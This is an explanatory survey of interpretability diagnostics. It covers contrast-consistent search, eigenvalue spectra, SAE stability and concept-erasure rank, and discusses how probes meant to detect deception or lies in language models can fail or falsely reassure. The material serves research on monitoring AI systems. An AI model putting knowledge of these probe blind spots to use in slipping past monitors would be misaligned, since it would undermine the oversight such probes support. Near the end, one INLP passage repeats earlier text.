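# Interpretability methods that can report their own failure or underdetermination

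## When an interpretability method can say that it has failed

Interpretability researchers look inside trained neural networks for the concepts and computations behind their behaviour. A typical result is a direction in the network that encodes whether a sentence is true, or a small part of the network that performs a task. Some methods also produce a number or pattern that may show that the search found nothing, that the result mixes several concepts, or that a quite different answer would have passed the same test. Such a number or pattern is a diagnostic if a researcher can compute it without knowing the right answer.

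Diagnostics matter because there is usually no known right answer to compare a method's output with. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. It is a system for checking the descriptions that a language model writes of a model's internal features, for which no reference descriptions exist.

### What the methods look at

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept has its own direction, so that moving an activation along it makes the concept stronger or weaker.

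A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry a concept. Most probes learn from labelled examples, but Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, study Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS uses contrast pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one concept, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". It searches for a direction that gives the two sentences probabilities adding up to one.

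Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a concept in advance. The SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. For an activation x, it computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation, usually with a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. According to Kim and colleagues, a dictionary usually has 16,384 to 262,144 features, fewer than 1% of which are active on a given input. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept.

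*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. It measures a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different answer from the whole network.

### Four states behind one disappointing result

Suppose a researcher looks for a concept of deception in a model, but the probe barely does better than chance, or no SAE feature fits. At least four different situations could produce this result.

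The concept may be absent, meaning that the model does not represent it in the form the method can detect. For example, a linear probe detects only concepts stored as directions, so a concept stored in another form counts as absent for that probe even if the model uses it all the time.

A probe may also do poorly because the concept is present but entangled with another. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b using COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects in which the model chooses between two answers. The probe averaged 59% accuracy over 30 random starts on the answer token, where guessing gives 50%. The two answers often differ in how pleasant they are as well as in truth, and the strongest contrast in the activations followed pleasantness. A second direction in the same activations picked out the true answer 70% of the time, so the probe's poor accuracy did not show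 that the model lacked a representation of truth on COPA.

A result can also be non-unique, meaning that different results satisfy the method's criteria equally well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Yet the features in that smaller group spanned much the same region of activation space each time, and the SAEs differed in the axes they used to describe it. Failing to find one such feature in a second SAE is therefore poor evidence that the underlying structure is absent. Circuit research has the same difficulty. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often claims about circuits flip when analysts make different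 defensible choices. According to the paper, the strongest objection to its design is that a circuit search may simply pick one of a set of subgraphs that behave identically.

The remaining possibility is that the method itself failed, through too little data or poor optimisation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, 2% of the features passed a strict test for a counterpart in the reference SAE after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% passed after 50 million. A concept missing from the SAE trained on the least data might well have appeared with more data. When a language model writes the feature descriptions, that step can fail too. Kim and colleagues point out that a description may score low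 because the feature responds to a jumble of unrelated texts, or because the describer missed a real pattern, such as a shared word ending. The score alone does not distinguish these cases.

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps to keep some of these states apart. It concerns two SAEs, one trained on a full sample of activations and one on a random fraction of it. As the sample grows, the two sets of features converge, apart from their order, under four conditions:

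- both runs have the same training objective;
- the average loss on each sample approaches the loss over the whole population;
- the optimiser approaches the best solution for its sample;
- all the best solutions for the population contain the same features.

Too little data leaves the sample loss far from the population loss, and a bad optimiser violates the third condition. Non-uniqueness violates the last condition, and more data of the same kind cannot fix it. The conditions don't require a feature to represent a single concept, so two SAEs could learn exactly the same feature even if it mixes several concepts.

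### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Statisticians have terms for cases in which more data does not help, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to interpretability. The estimand is the quantity that would answer a researcher's question. It may be a correlation, the effect of an intervention or a counterfactual, which are the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class, so the evidence determines that value even though it does not determine which hypothesis is true.

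If the only observation about two unknown numbers, a and b, is that a + b = 5, the equivalence class contains infinitely many pairs, including a = 2 with b = 3, a = 4 with b = 1, and a = −10 with b = 15. The sum is identifiable because it is 5 in every pair, but a is not, because its value changes from pair to pair. Repeating a noisy measurement of the sum gives a more precise estimate of the sum but doesn't narrow down a. Learning that 2a + 2b = 10 doesn't help either, because it is the same constraint. Learning that a − b = 1 would determine both numbers, since a must then be 3 and b must be 2.

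Assumptions can also shrink the class. If a and b must be non-negative whole numbers, six pairs remain. An answer that isn't unique can still rule out many possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a shopping version, in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples.

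The same arithmetic applies to an autoencoder that stores the amount of speech in a recording as u and the amount of music as v. A second autoencoder could store u + v and u − v, and its decoder could recover u as half the sum of the two stored numbers and v as half their difference. Both autoencoders rebuild the recording equally well, but neither number in the second measures speech alone. Joshi and colleagues make the general argument that any reversible remixing of the stored numbers leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, provided that the decoder undoes it. The sparsity penalty in an SAE excludes many remixings but does not guarantee a unique solution, since several sparse solutions can score about the same.

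A diagnostic that has the same value for every member of an equivalence class cannot show that the class has more than one member. Reconstruction error is such a diagnostic for the two autoencoders above. Evidence of non-uniqueness has to come from elsewhere, such as a second solution that someone has produced or a count showing fewer independent measurements than unknowns.

Entanglement and non-uniqueness often occur together because both can come from data with too little variety. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic change together in every text a researcher collects, no analysis of those texts can test whether the two vary separately. A probe will find a direction that mixes them, and many ways of dividing that direction into a sentiment part and a topic part will fit equally well. Texts in which sentiment changes while topic stays fixed would address both problems.

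### Diagnostics, outside validation and two kinds of error

A diagnostic uses only the method's own inputs and outputs, while outside validation compares the result with an answer the researcher has from another source, such as labels or artificial data with a known structure. The COPA study contains both. Schouten and Bloem could see without labels that two directions stood out where a clean set of contrast pairs should give one. They had to read examples to discover that the stronger direction followed sentiment, and they needed the dataset's labels to obtain the 70% figure for the other. Gerasimov and colleagues also used outside validation, building artificial data from features they had chosen. The SAEs recovered the region those features occupied but not the individual features. This result supports the researchers' reading of the GPT-2 runs, where no list of true features exists.

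Agreement among judges can be mistaken for outside validation. Kim and colleagues use three describers and three scoring metrics for each feature and treat consensus as a proxy for reliability. They acknowledge that the describers may share a bias, which could lead them all to agree on a wrong description. Their system includes human reviewers for this reason, but a person reading a few dozen text snippets has no known correct description to check against either.

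One way a diagnostic can err is by raising a false alarm, reporting a problem when the result is sound. For example, the order of features in an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary, so two runs may learn identical features but number them differently. Comparing features by number would then suggest almost total disagreement, so researchers first match each feature with its closest counterpart. A subtler false alarm arises if someone treats every feature that fails to recur as noise, given the stable regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

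The opposite error is false reassurance, when a diagnostic looks healthy but the result is not. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well a language model could still predict the next token when using activations reconstructed by SAEs. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did only modestly worse than the reference. By this measure, the Gemma dictionary looked nearly finished, yet 98% of its features failed the matching test. The measurement was correct about reconstruction, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about the features.

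Many diagnostics also need a cut-off, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. A stricter cut-off raises more false alarms over features that differ slightly, while a looser one treats more features as the same when they have little in common. Which error is worse depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model has no concept of deception, a false alarm leads to some extra work, while false reassurance may leave the concept in place and unexamined.

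### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

In philosophy of science, underdetermination means that the evidence fails to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two forms of it. The holist form, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, concerns failed predictions. A prediction follows only from a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so its failure shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which. A researcher whose probe gives disappointing results is in this position. The contrastive form concerns success, when the same evidence supports rival theories equally well. Méloux and colleagues illustrate it with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, compares using a pendulum of length l at angle θ. The Lagrangian formulation describes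 the pendulum by position and velocity and derives its motion from kinetic energy minus potential energy. The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum and derives the motion from the sum of the two energies. Both lead to the same equation, in which l times the angular acceleration equals −g sin θ, with g the strength of gravity, so no observation of the swing can favour one over the other. Whether they are rivals is disputed. Physics books generally treat them as two notations for one theory, in which case the evidence leaves no important question unanswered. North argues that their mathematical and metaphysical differences may be large enough to make them distinct theories. Many philosophers also refuse to give up a good theory merely because an equivalent rival might exist, and ask to see the rival first. Interpretability researchers can show such rivals in very small networks,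 where Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that reproduce the same behaviour without error.

### Families of diagnostics

Six families of diagnostics differ in which of the four states they can reveal. The entries below list what each family can reveal under favourable conditions.

| Diagnostic | What it measures | States it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue spectrum | How strongly contrast pairs differ along each of a set of directions | Entangled, if several values stand out; non-unique, if the leading values are equal; absent, if none stands out |
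| Rank | The number of independent directions in a set of measurements | Non-unique, if there are fewer independent measurements than unknowns; entangled, if two concepts vary along one direction; method failure, if the data are too few |
| Stability across seeds | The share of results that recur when training starts from other random values | Non-unique or method failure, without separating them |
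| Reconstruction error | The part of the activations that the result does not rebuild | Method failure, if the error is large |
| Number of rival explanations | How many different explanations pass the same test | Non-unique, if there are several; absent or method failure, if there are none |
| Bound | A limit on how large an effect the method can have missed | Absent, if the limit is close to zero; method failure, if the limit is too loose to exclude anything |

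## Eigenvalue spectra in probes trained on contrast pairs

Contrast pairs work well for probing if they differ in one concept and the model represents that concept along one direction. Contrast-Consistent Search doesn't show whether either condition holds. In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem rewrote the method as an eigenvalue problem. Solving it gives a list of eigenvalues, called a spectrum, which can show whether the pairs differ along one direction, several or none.

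### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out what a model represents as true even when its output is false. They answered each yes-or-no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations x₊ and x₋ for the two versions. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word. To remove that difference, they subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from every x₊ and the mean "No" activation from every x₋.

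The probe turns an activation into a probability, p(x) = σ(θ·x), where θ is a direction and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The original version also adds a constant to θ·x.) Training looks for the θ that minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

- the consistency loss, [p(x₊) + p(x₋) − 1]²;
- the confidence loss, which is the square of the smaller of p(x₊) and p(x₋).

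A probe could bring the consistency loss to zero by giving every sentence a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises this answer.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model's activations stayed above 80%.

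They trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a low loss is not evidence that the probe has found truth. For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, even at random, a probe that outputs h for x₊ and 1 − h for x₋ has no consistency loss, because the outputs add up to one, and no confidence loss, because one of them is zero. A second theorem shows how to turn any CCS probe into one that has the same loss but classifies the questions in any other way. The theorems show that all these rules have the same loss, but not that a linear probe can express every such rule or that training would find it.

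Repeating training from different random starts gives some warning. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b with 30 seeds for each of nine datasets, using the activation at either the answer token or the full stop after it. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation in per cent.

| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
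| sp_en_trans (Spanish–English translations) | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| amazon (product reviews) | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| imdb (film reviews) | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| snli (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| copa (causes and effects) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| rte (does one sentence follow from another?) | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

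The spread is wide on several of the harder datasets, but COPA at the full stop has a spread of only two points around chance. Different seeds can lead to the same useless direction. When they lead to different directions, the spread doesn't show what those directions are.

### From two losses to one eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem removed each loss in turn, on the five datasets where CCS worked well, to see what it contributes. The confidence loss alone gave average accuracies between 81% and 100%, and the consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%. They then tried to exclude the answer of 0.5 without the confidence loss, by fixing the length of θ and discarding directions in which the data do not vary. Accuracy stayed low, which suggests that the confidence loss does more than exclude that answer.

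The confidence loss also pulls θ towards directions of high variance. This helps because consistency means little where activations hardly vary. Let a = θ·x₊ and b = θ·x₋ be the positions of a pair along θ. Since σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), the two probabilities add up to one exactly when a + b = 0. If a and b are both close to zero for every pair, their sum is too, whatever the sentences mean. But a preference for high variance also makes CCS miss a concept that the model encodes faintly. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose relative contrast consistency, which requires a + b to be small compared with a and b themselves.

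This requirement needs only sums of squares. Let X₊ be the matrix whose rows are the activations x₊, and X₋ the matrix of their partners in the same order. The sum matrix C = X₊ + X₋ contains what the members of each pair share, and the difference matrix D = X₊ − X₋ contains what distinguishes them. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already built a loss from the same sums and differences, though without making them relative to the overall variance. Along θ,

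Σ(a + b)² = Σ(a² + b²) + 2Σab

Σ(a − b)² = Σ(a² + b²) − 2Σab

In matrix form, with ᵀ for the transpose, these equations are CᵀC = V + K and DᵀD = V − K. The matrix V = X₊ᵀX₊ + X₋ᵀX₋ measures the overall variation, and K = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊ measures how much the members of a pair vary together.

There are two ways to compare C or D with V:

- The difference form subtracts V, leaving K for the sum matrix and −K for the difference matrix.
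- The ratio form divides by V. It solves DᵀDθ = μVθ, where the eigenvalue μ equals Σ(a − b)² / Σ(a² + b²).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. For a symmetric matrix such as −K, the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue is the unit direction θ that maximises θᵀ(−K)θ. Each later eigenvector maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. One calculation finds them all without a random start.

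Schouten and Bloem hoped to get two different directions from the sum matrix C and the difference matrix D. C should give n, the direction that best classifies the members of a pair, because the pair's positions cancel along it. D should give t, the direction in which x₋ must move to reach x₊. But K and −K have the same eigenvectors in opposite order. In the ratio form, C and D give eigenvalues 1 + κ and 1 − κ for the same directions, where κ is the ratio of K to V along each direction. In both forms, n and t are therefore the same direction.

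Suppose, in two dimensions, that truth moves activations along (1, 0) and an unrelated topic moves them with the same strength along (1, 1). The intervening direction is then (1, 0), and the classifying direction is (1, −1), along which topic has no effect. The difference form returns roughly (1, −0.62), about 32° from the intervening direction and 13° from the classifying one. The ratio form returns exactly the classifying direction, which is 45° from the intervening one. A probe that classifies well can therefore still be a poor direction to add to a model's activations.

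### Reading a spectrum

The ratio form has a convenient scale. Suppose four contrast pairs vary along three axes: truth, which flips within every pair; topic, which both members of a pair share; and noise, which is unrelated between the two members. Each cell in the first four rows gives the positions of x₊ and x₋.

| | Truth | Topic | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Pair 2 | −1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, −1 |
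| Pair 3 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Pair 4 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Σ(a² + b²) | 8 | 36 | 8 |
| Σ(a − b)² | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Ratio μ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, and truth has the largest, although topic varies most in the data. Dividing every truth value by ten would leave truth's eigenvalue at 2 in the ratio form but reduce it from 16 − 8 = 8 to 0.08 in the difference form. The difference form therefore still favours properties that the model encodes strongly.

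Values between 1 and 2 arise when a property flips in only some pairs. If a property with two equal and opposite values flips in a share q of the pairs and stays the same in the rest, its ratio is 2q. An answer's pleasantness might flip in three quarters of the pairs and so have a ratio of 1.5. Given many more pairs than dimensions, four typical spectra are easy to tell apart:

| Highest ratios | Reading |
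|---|---|
| 1.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | The pairs isolate one contrast. |
| 1.9, 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 | The pairs contain two contrasts, and the data determine a direction for each. |
| 1.9, 1.9, 1.0, 1.0 | The pairs contain two contrasts, but the data determine only the plane they lie in. |
| 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | The pairs show no linear contrast. |

When two eigenvalues are equal, the choice of directions is arbitrary because any mixture of the two directions has the same eigenvalue. For example, if truth and pleasantness both flip in every pair, their sum does too, and every direction in the plane they span has a ratio of 2. Two perfect contrasts always tie in the ratio form, but the difference form can separate them if the model encodes one more strongly than the other.

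Near-ties cause trouble too, because a sample gives only an estimate of the matrix. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the resulting error in an eigenvector:

sin(angle) ≤ 2 × (size of the error in the matrix) / (gap to the nearest eigenvalue)

The gap is between eigenvalues of the true matrix, and the size of the error is the most that the error matrix stretches any unit vector. For the ratio form, the bound applies after a researcher rescales the activations so that V is the same in every direction. With top eigenvalues of 1.9 and 1.2 and an error of 0.1, the sine is at most 0.29, so the estimated direction is within 17° of the true one. With eigenvalues of 1.9 and 1.8, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because a sine cannot exceed 1. The plane of the top two directions may still be stable, since its error depends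 on the gap between the second and third eigenvalues. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) reports that the classical bound needs a gap about ten times the error to be useful, and derives bounds for smaller gaps.

### Results on nine datasets

The eigenproblems were almost as accurate as CCS. On the five datasets where CCS was reliable, the difference form came within one percentage point of the median CCS run at both tokens. On the other four, both forms scored between the worst and best CCS runs. For SNLI at the answer token, CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across runs, while the difference form scored 82% and the ratio form 73%.

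Making the contrast relative mattered most at the full stop. A simpler method from Burns and colleagues takes the top principal component of D, the direction along which the differences vary most. It scored 56% on comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the difference form scored 93%, 99% and 93%. One of the principal components was accurate, but it ranked fourth for comparisons and second for cities and Amazon reviews.

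Schouten and Bloem published spectra for the difference form only, so the values are not on the scale from 0 to 2. The first eigenvalue is well separated from the rest for Amazon reviews, as are the first two for COPA, while SNLI has a more diffuse spectrum. CCS was unreliable on the datasets with flatter spectra. This is the main evidence that the diagnostic works, and it comes from visually comparing nine datasets at one layer of one model.

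COPA is a case where a second eigenvalue can add information. The evidence that its top direction follows sentiment comes from the examples with the most extreme activations. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. Pairs with little emotional difference, such as a car accelerating or its door opening, scored close to zero. The researchers printed ten strong examples and six weak ones but did not test the sentiment interpretation against sentiment labels.

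The second direction reached 70% accuracy, slightly above the 68% of the best of the 30 CCS runs. Ordinary principal components gave similar results. The second component of D reached 71% on COPA and 68% on RTE, where CCS was close to chance. The spectrum contributed a reason to look past the first direction.

Researchers can also use the method to search for several directions deliberately. For the cities dataset, Schouten and Bloem wrote four sentences about each city, affirming or denying that it is in the right or wrong country. They stacked the six pairwise differences between the four activations into one D. The first eigenvector separated true sentences from false ones. The second separated sentences by whether they would be true with any negation removed, and the third separated affirmations from denials.

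This result agrees with earlier work that found truth and polarity in a shared subspace. The informative finding is that the same three directions work across held-out cities. The number of directions is less informative, because each city's four points can differ from their average in at most three independent directions. The orthogonality of the eigenvectors is not a discovery about Llama-2 either, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal.

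### A clean spectrum does not identify the concept

Any property that flips within each pair can produce a single high eigenvalue. Farquhar and colleagues created such properties by adding irrelevant text to film reviews. In one experiment they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and trained 50 probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

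CCS can find a word that both members of a pair contain. A comment in the LessWrong thread *Discussion challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge* explains that the model can encode the combination of the added word and the answer, for instance whether the prompt has "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative". This combination flips when the answer changes, and subtracting the two means doesn't remove it. In the ratio form, a direction for it would have an eigenvalue near 2.

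Another experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment and, unlike the "Banana" probes, did not split into two groups. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion either, because a direction for whether the answer matches the word in her sentence would give the same results. Nobody appears to have run a contrastive eigenproblem on these prompts. If one property dominates as strongly as the agreement among seeds suggests, the spectrum would look clean and be falsely reassuring.

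Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that CCS fails to generalise in very basic ways. They also argue that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth. This argument applies equally to the eigenproblem, which replaces the loss but keeps consistency as the criterion.

More realistic data have the same problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except ensembles of principal-component probes tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no labels to check against. The exception fits the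 COPA result, since the ensembles draw on many directions instead of the most prominent one.

A clean spectrum may still reflect a mixture of properties. If truth and pleasantness changed together in every pair, they would share one eigenvalue. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case of exact confounding, in which a probe is trained only on contexts where the model complies with a prescribed answer. The probe then cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, even though the model's activations still carry the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) recommend training data in which truth varies independently of such properties. Many of the eight probes they tested failed when models played characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists.

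A flat spectrum can also mislead. If the answer to every question in the dataset is "Yes", every x₊ is true and every x₋ is false, so subtracting each group's mean removes the difference in truth along with the difference in the final word. The spectrum might then show no contrast even though the model represents truth well. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS got significantly worse when all the solutions in a set of mathematics problems were correct. However, it did as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect, which this reasoning doesn't explain.

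The spectrum also describes only the data used to compute it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS usually beat chance when the context was empty but did worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation. A direction that isolates one contrast in short prompts may therefore give reversed answers in other contexts. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) addresses a narrower version of this problem with two scores that measure whether a CCS probe stays coherent when a statement is inverted.

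### VINC and other closed-form probes

Other researchers had already replaced CCS with eigenproblems, mainly to improve accuracy. Emmons (2023) observed in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that methods without the consistency loss reach 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy. The variance of the differences between paired activations accounts for most of CCS's accuracy.

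VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance) builds on this observation. It searches for a direction along which activations vary a lot, paraphrases of a sentence stay close together, and the two members of a contrast pair move in opposite directions. The researcher chooses a weight for each criterion, and the probe is the top eigenvector of the weighted sum of the corresponding matrices. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that offers VINC as a faster alternative to CCS. A later version, VINC-S, adds a term for labelled examples.

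EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the average activations on true and false statements. The group called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

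Without paraphrases, VINC's negative-covariance matrix is −K up to a constant, so VINC with that term alone is the difference form. EleutherAI found the term harmful when they averaged over all layers, although adding the variance term helped. The activations in their training pairs differed from those the models had seen in fine-tuning, which limits the comparison. Even so, a contrast that stands out in the training pairs may not predict truth in a new setting.

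Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, group similar activations and normalise each group separately to remove unwanted contrasts before fitting a probe. This can improve accuracy, but it removes contrasts that a spectrum would have shown.

### High eigenvalues from too few pairs

With too few pairs, the ratio form produces perfect contrasts even from pure noise. After centring, N pairs supply at most N − 1 independent sum vectors. If the activations have more than N − 1 dimensions, some direction is at right angles to all the sums. Along that direction, the two positions in each pair cancel exactly, so the ratio is 2 unless all the positions are zero.

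Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 pairs, while an activation in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions. With 600 pairs of random vectors of that length, 599 ratios would be exactly 2 and 599 would be exactly 0. The data would not vary in the remaining directions, so the eigenvalues would reflect only the size of the dataset. *Structure and Regularization of Fused Objectives in Kernel Discriminant Analysis* (2026) proves a similar result for methods that separate labelled classes. In some ratio forms with small samples, every finite eigenvalue depends only on the number of examples in each class.

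Once there are more pairs than dimensions, adding pairs lowers the top ratio only slowly. For Gaussian noise with d dimensions and N pairs (N > d), random-matrix theory predicts a top ratio near 1 + 2√(β(1 − β)), where β = d/2N. The ratio is about 1.87 with two pairs per dimension and still 1.44 with ten. Reaching 1.1 takes about 200 pairs per dimension, or about 800,000 pairs for Llama-2-7b. Reducing the activations to a few dozen dimensions first requires far fewer pairs, but may discard a faint concept.

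With the difference form, eigenvalues do not pile up at a perfect score, but noise still makes some of them positive. When the members of each pair are unrelated, half of the nonzero eigenvalues of −K are positive on average. A dataset with no contrast would therefore produce a gently declining list of positive values.

To separate real contrasts from chance, a researcher can find the directions on half the pairs and compute their ratios on the other half, where the ratio for a chance direction should fall to about 1. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) uses a similar check for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. It estimates a direction from each half of the topics and measures how well the two agree. Keeping each topic within one half prevents shared topics from inflating the agreement.

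The other check is to compute a null spectrum by matching each x₊ with the x₋ of a randomly chosen other pair. This leaves V unchanged but removes any real relation between partners. Eigenvalues from the real pairs count as evidence only if they exceed those from many shuffles. If the ratio form gives 2 for both the real and the shuffled pairs, the dataset is too small for the ratio to be informative.

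### The missing threshold

Schouten and Bloem give neither a cut-off for when an eigenvalue "stands out" nor a null spectrum, and no direct follow-up from 2026 appears to supply either. Related work has parts of what a threshold would need. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) measures the flatness of a spectrum by its effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total. The effective rank is 1 if a single direction holds the whole total and 10 if ten directions hold equal shares. In all 21 combinations of model and target, paired differences had a higher effective rank than activations containing the target concept. The paper cautions that this describes the spread of the spectrum, not how well steering with it would work.

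In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) solve an eigenproblem to filter unwanted properties out of a direction used to change a model's behaviour. When they drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics, filtering reduced the direction's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.85 to 0.07. But they tune the number of eigenvectors or fix it at 32, rather than using the spectrum to decide how many to keep.

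Statisticians working on other eigenproblems use the gaps between eigenvalues to decide whether axes can be interpreted individually. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing the observed gap with a justified estimate of the error. *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations* (2026) uses gaps to decide whether a claim may refer to one axis, only to a subspace, or to neither. Under that rule, a COPA-like spectrum with two close eigenvalues would support a claim about the plane spanned by their eigenvectors, but not the claim that one axis is sentiment and the other truth.

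A threshold would also need to be tested against results that matter in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) ran such a test on a simpler measure, the average cosine similarity between the individual pair differences and the steering vector made from them. Higher similarity predicted more successful steering across datasets. Contrastive eigenvalues have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

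## How many directions carry a concept, and whether they can be told apart

A contrastive spectrum shows how many contrasts stand out in one set of pairs. Researchers have also tried to count the directions that carry a single named concept by deleting directions from the activations until a probe can no longer detect the concept. The number of independent directions they delete is called the rank. Two common methods give very different ranks for the same concept, and neither rank measures how widely the model encodes it. We therefore can't infer from a high rank that the model spreads the concept widely, or from a rank of one that the concept has a single direction.

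### Erasing a concept round by round

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove information such as gender from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. For a concept with two classes, INLP repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, which gives a direction w of length one.
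2. Replace each vector x with x − (w·x)w, so that nothing remains along w.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the directions it uses, to the vectors of 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, after 35 rounds. The paper concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network could still recover gender from the remaining vectors with 85% accuracy.

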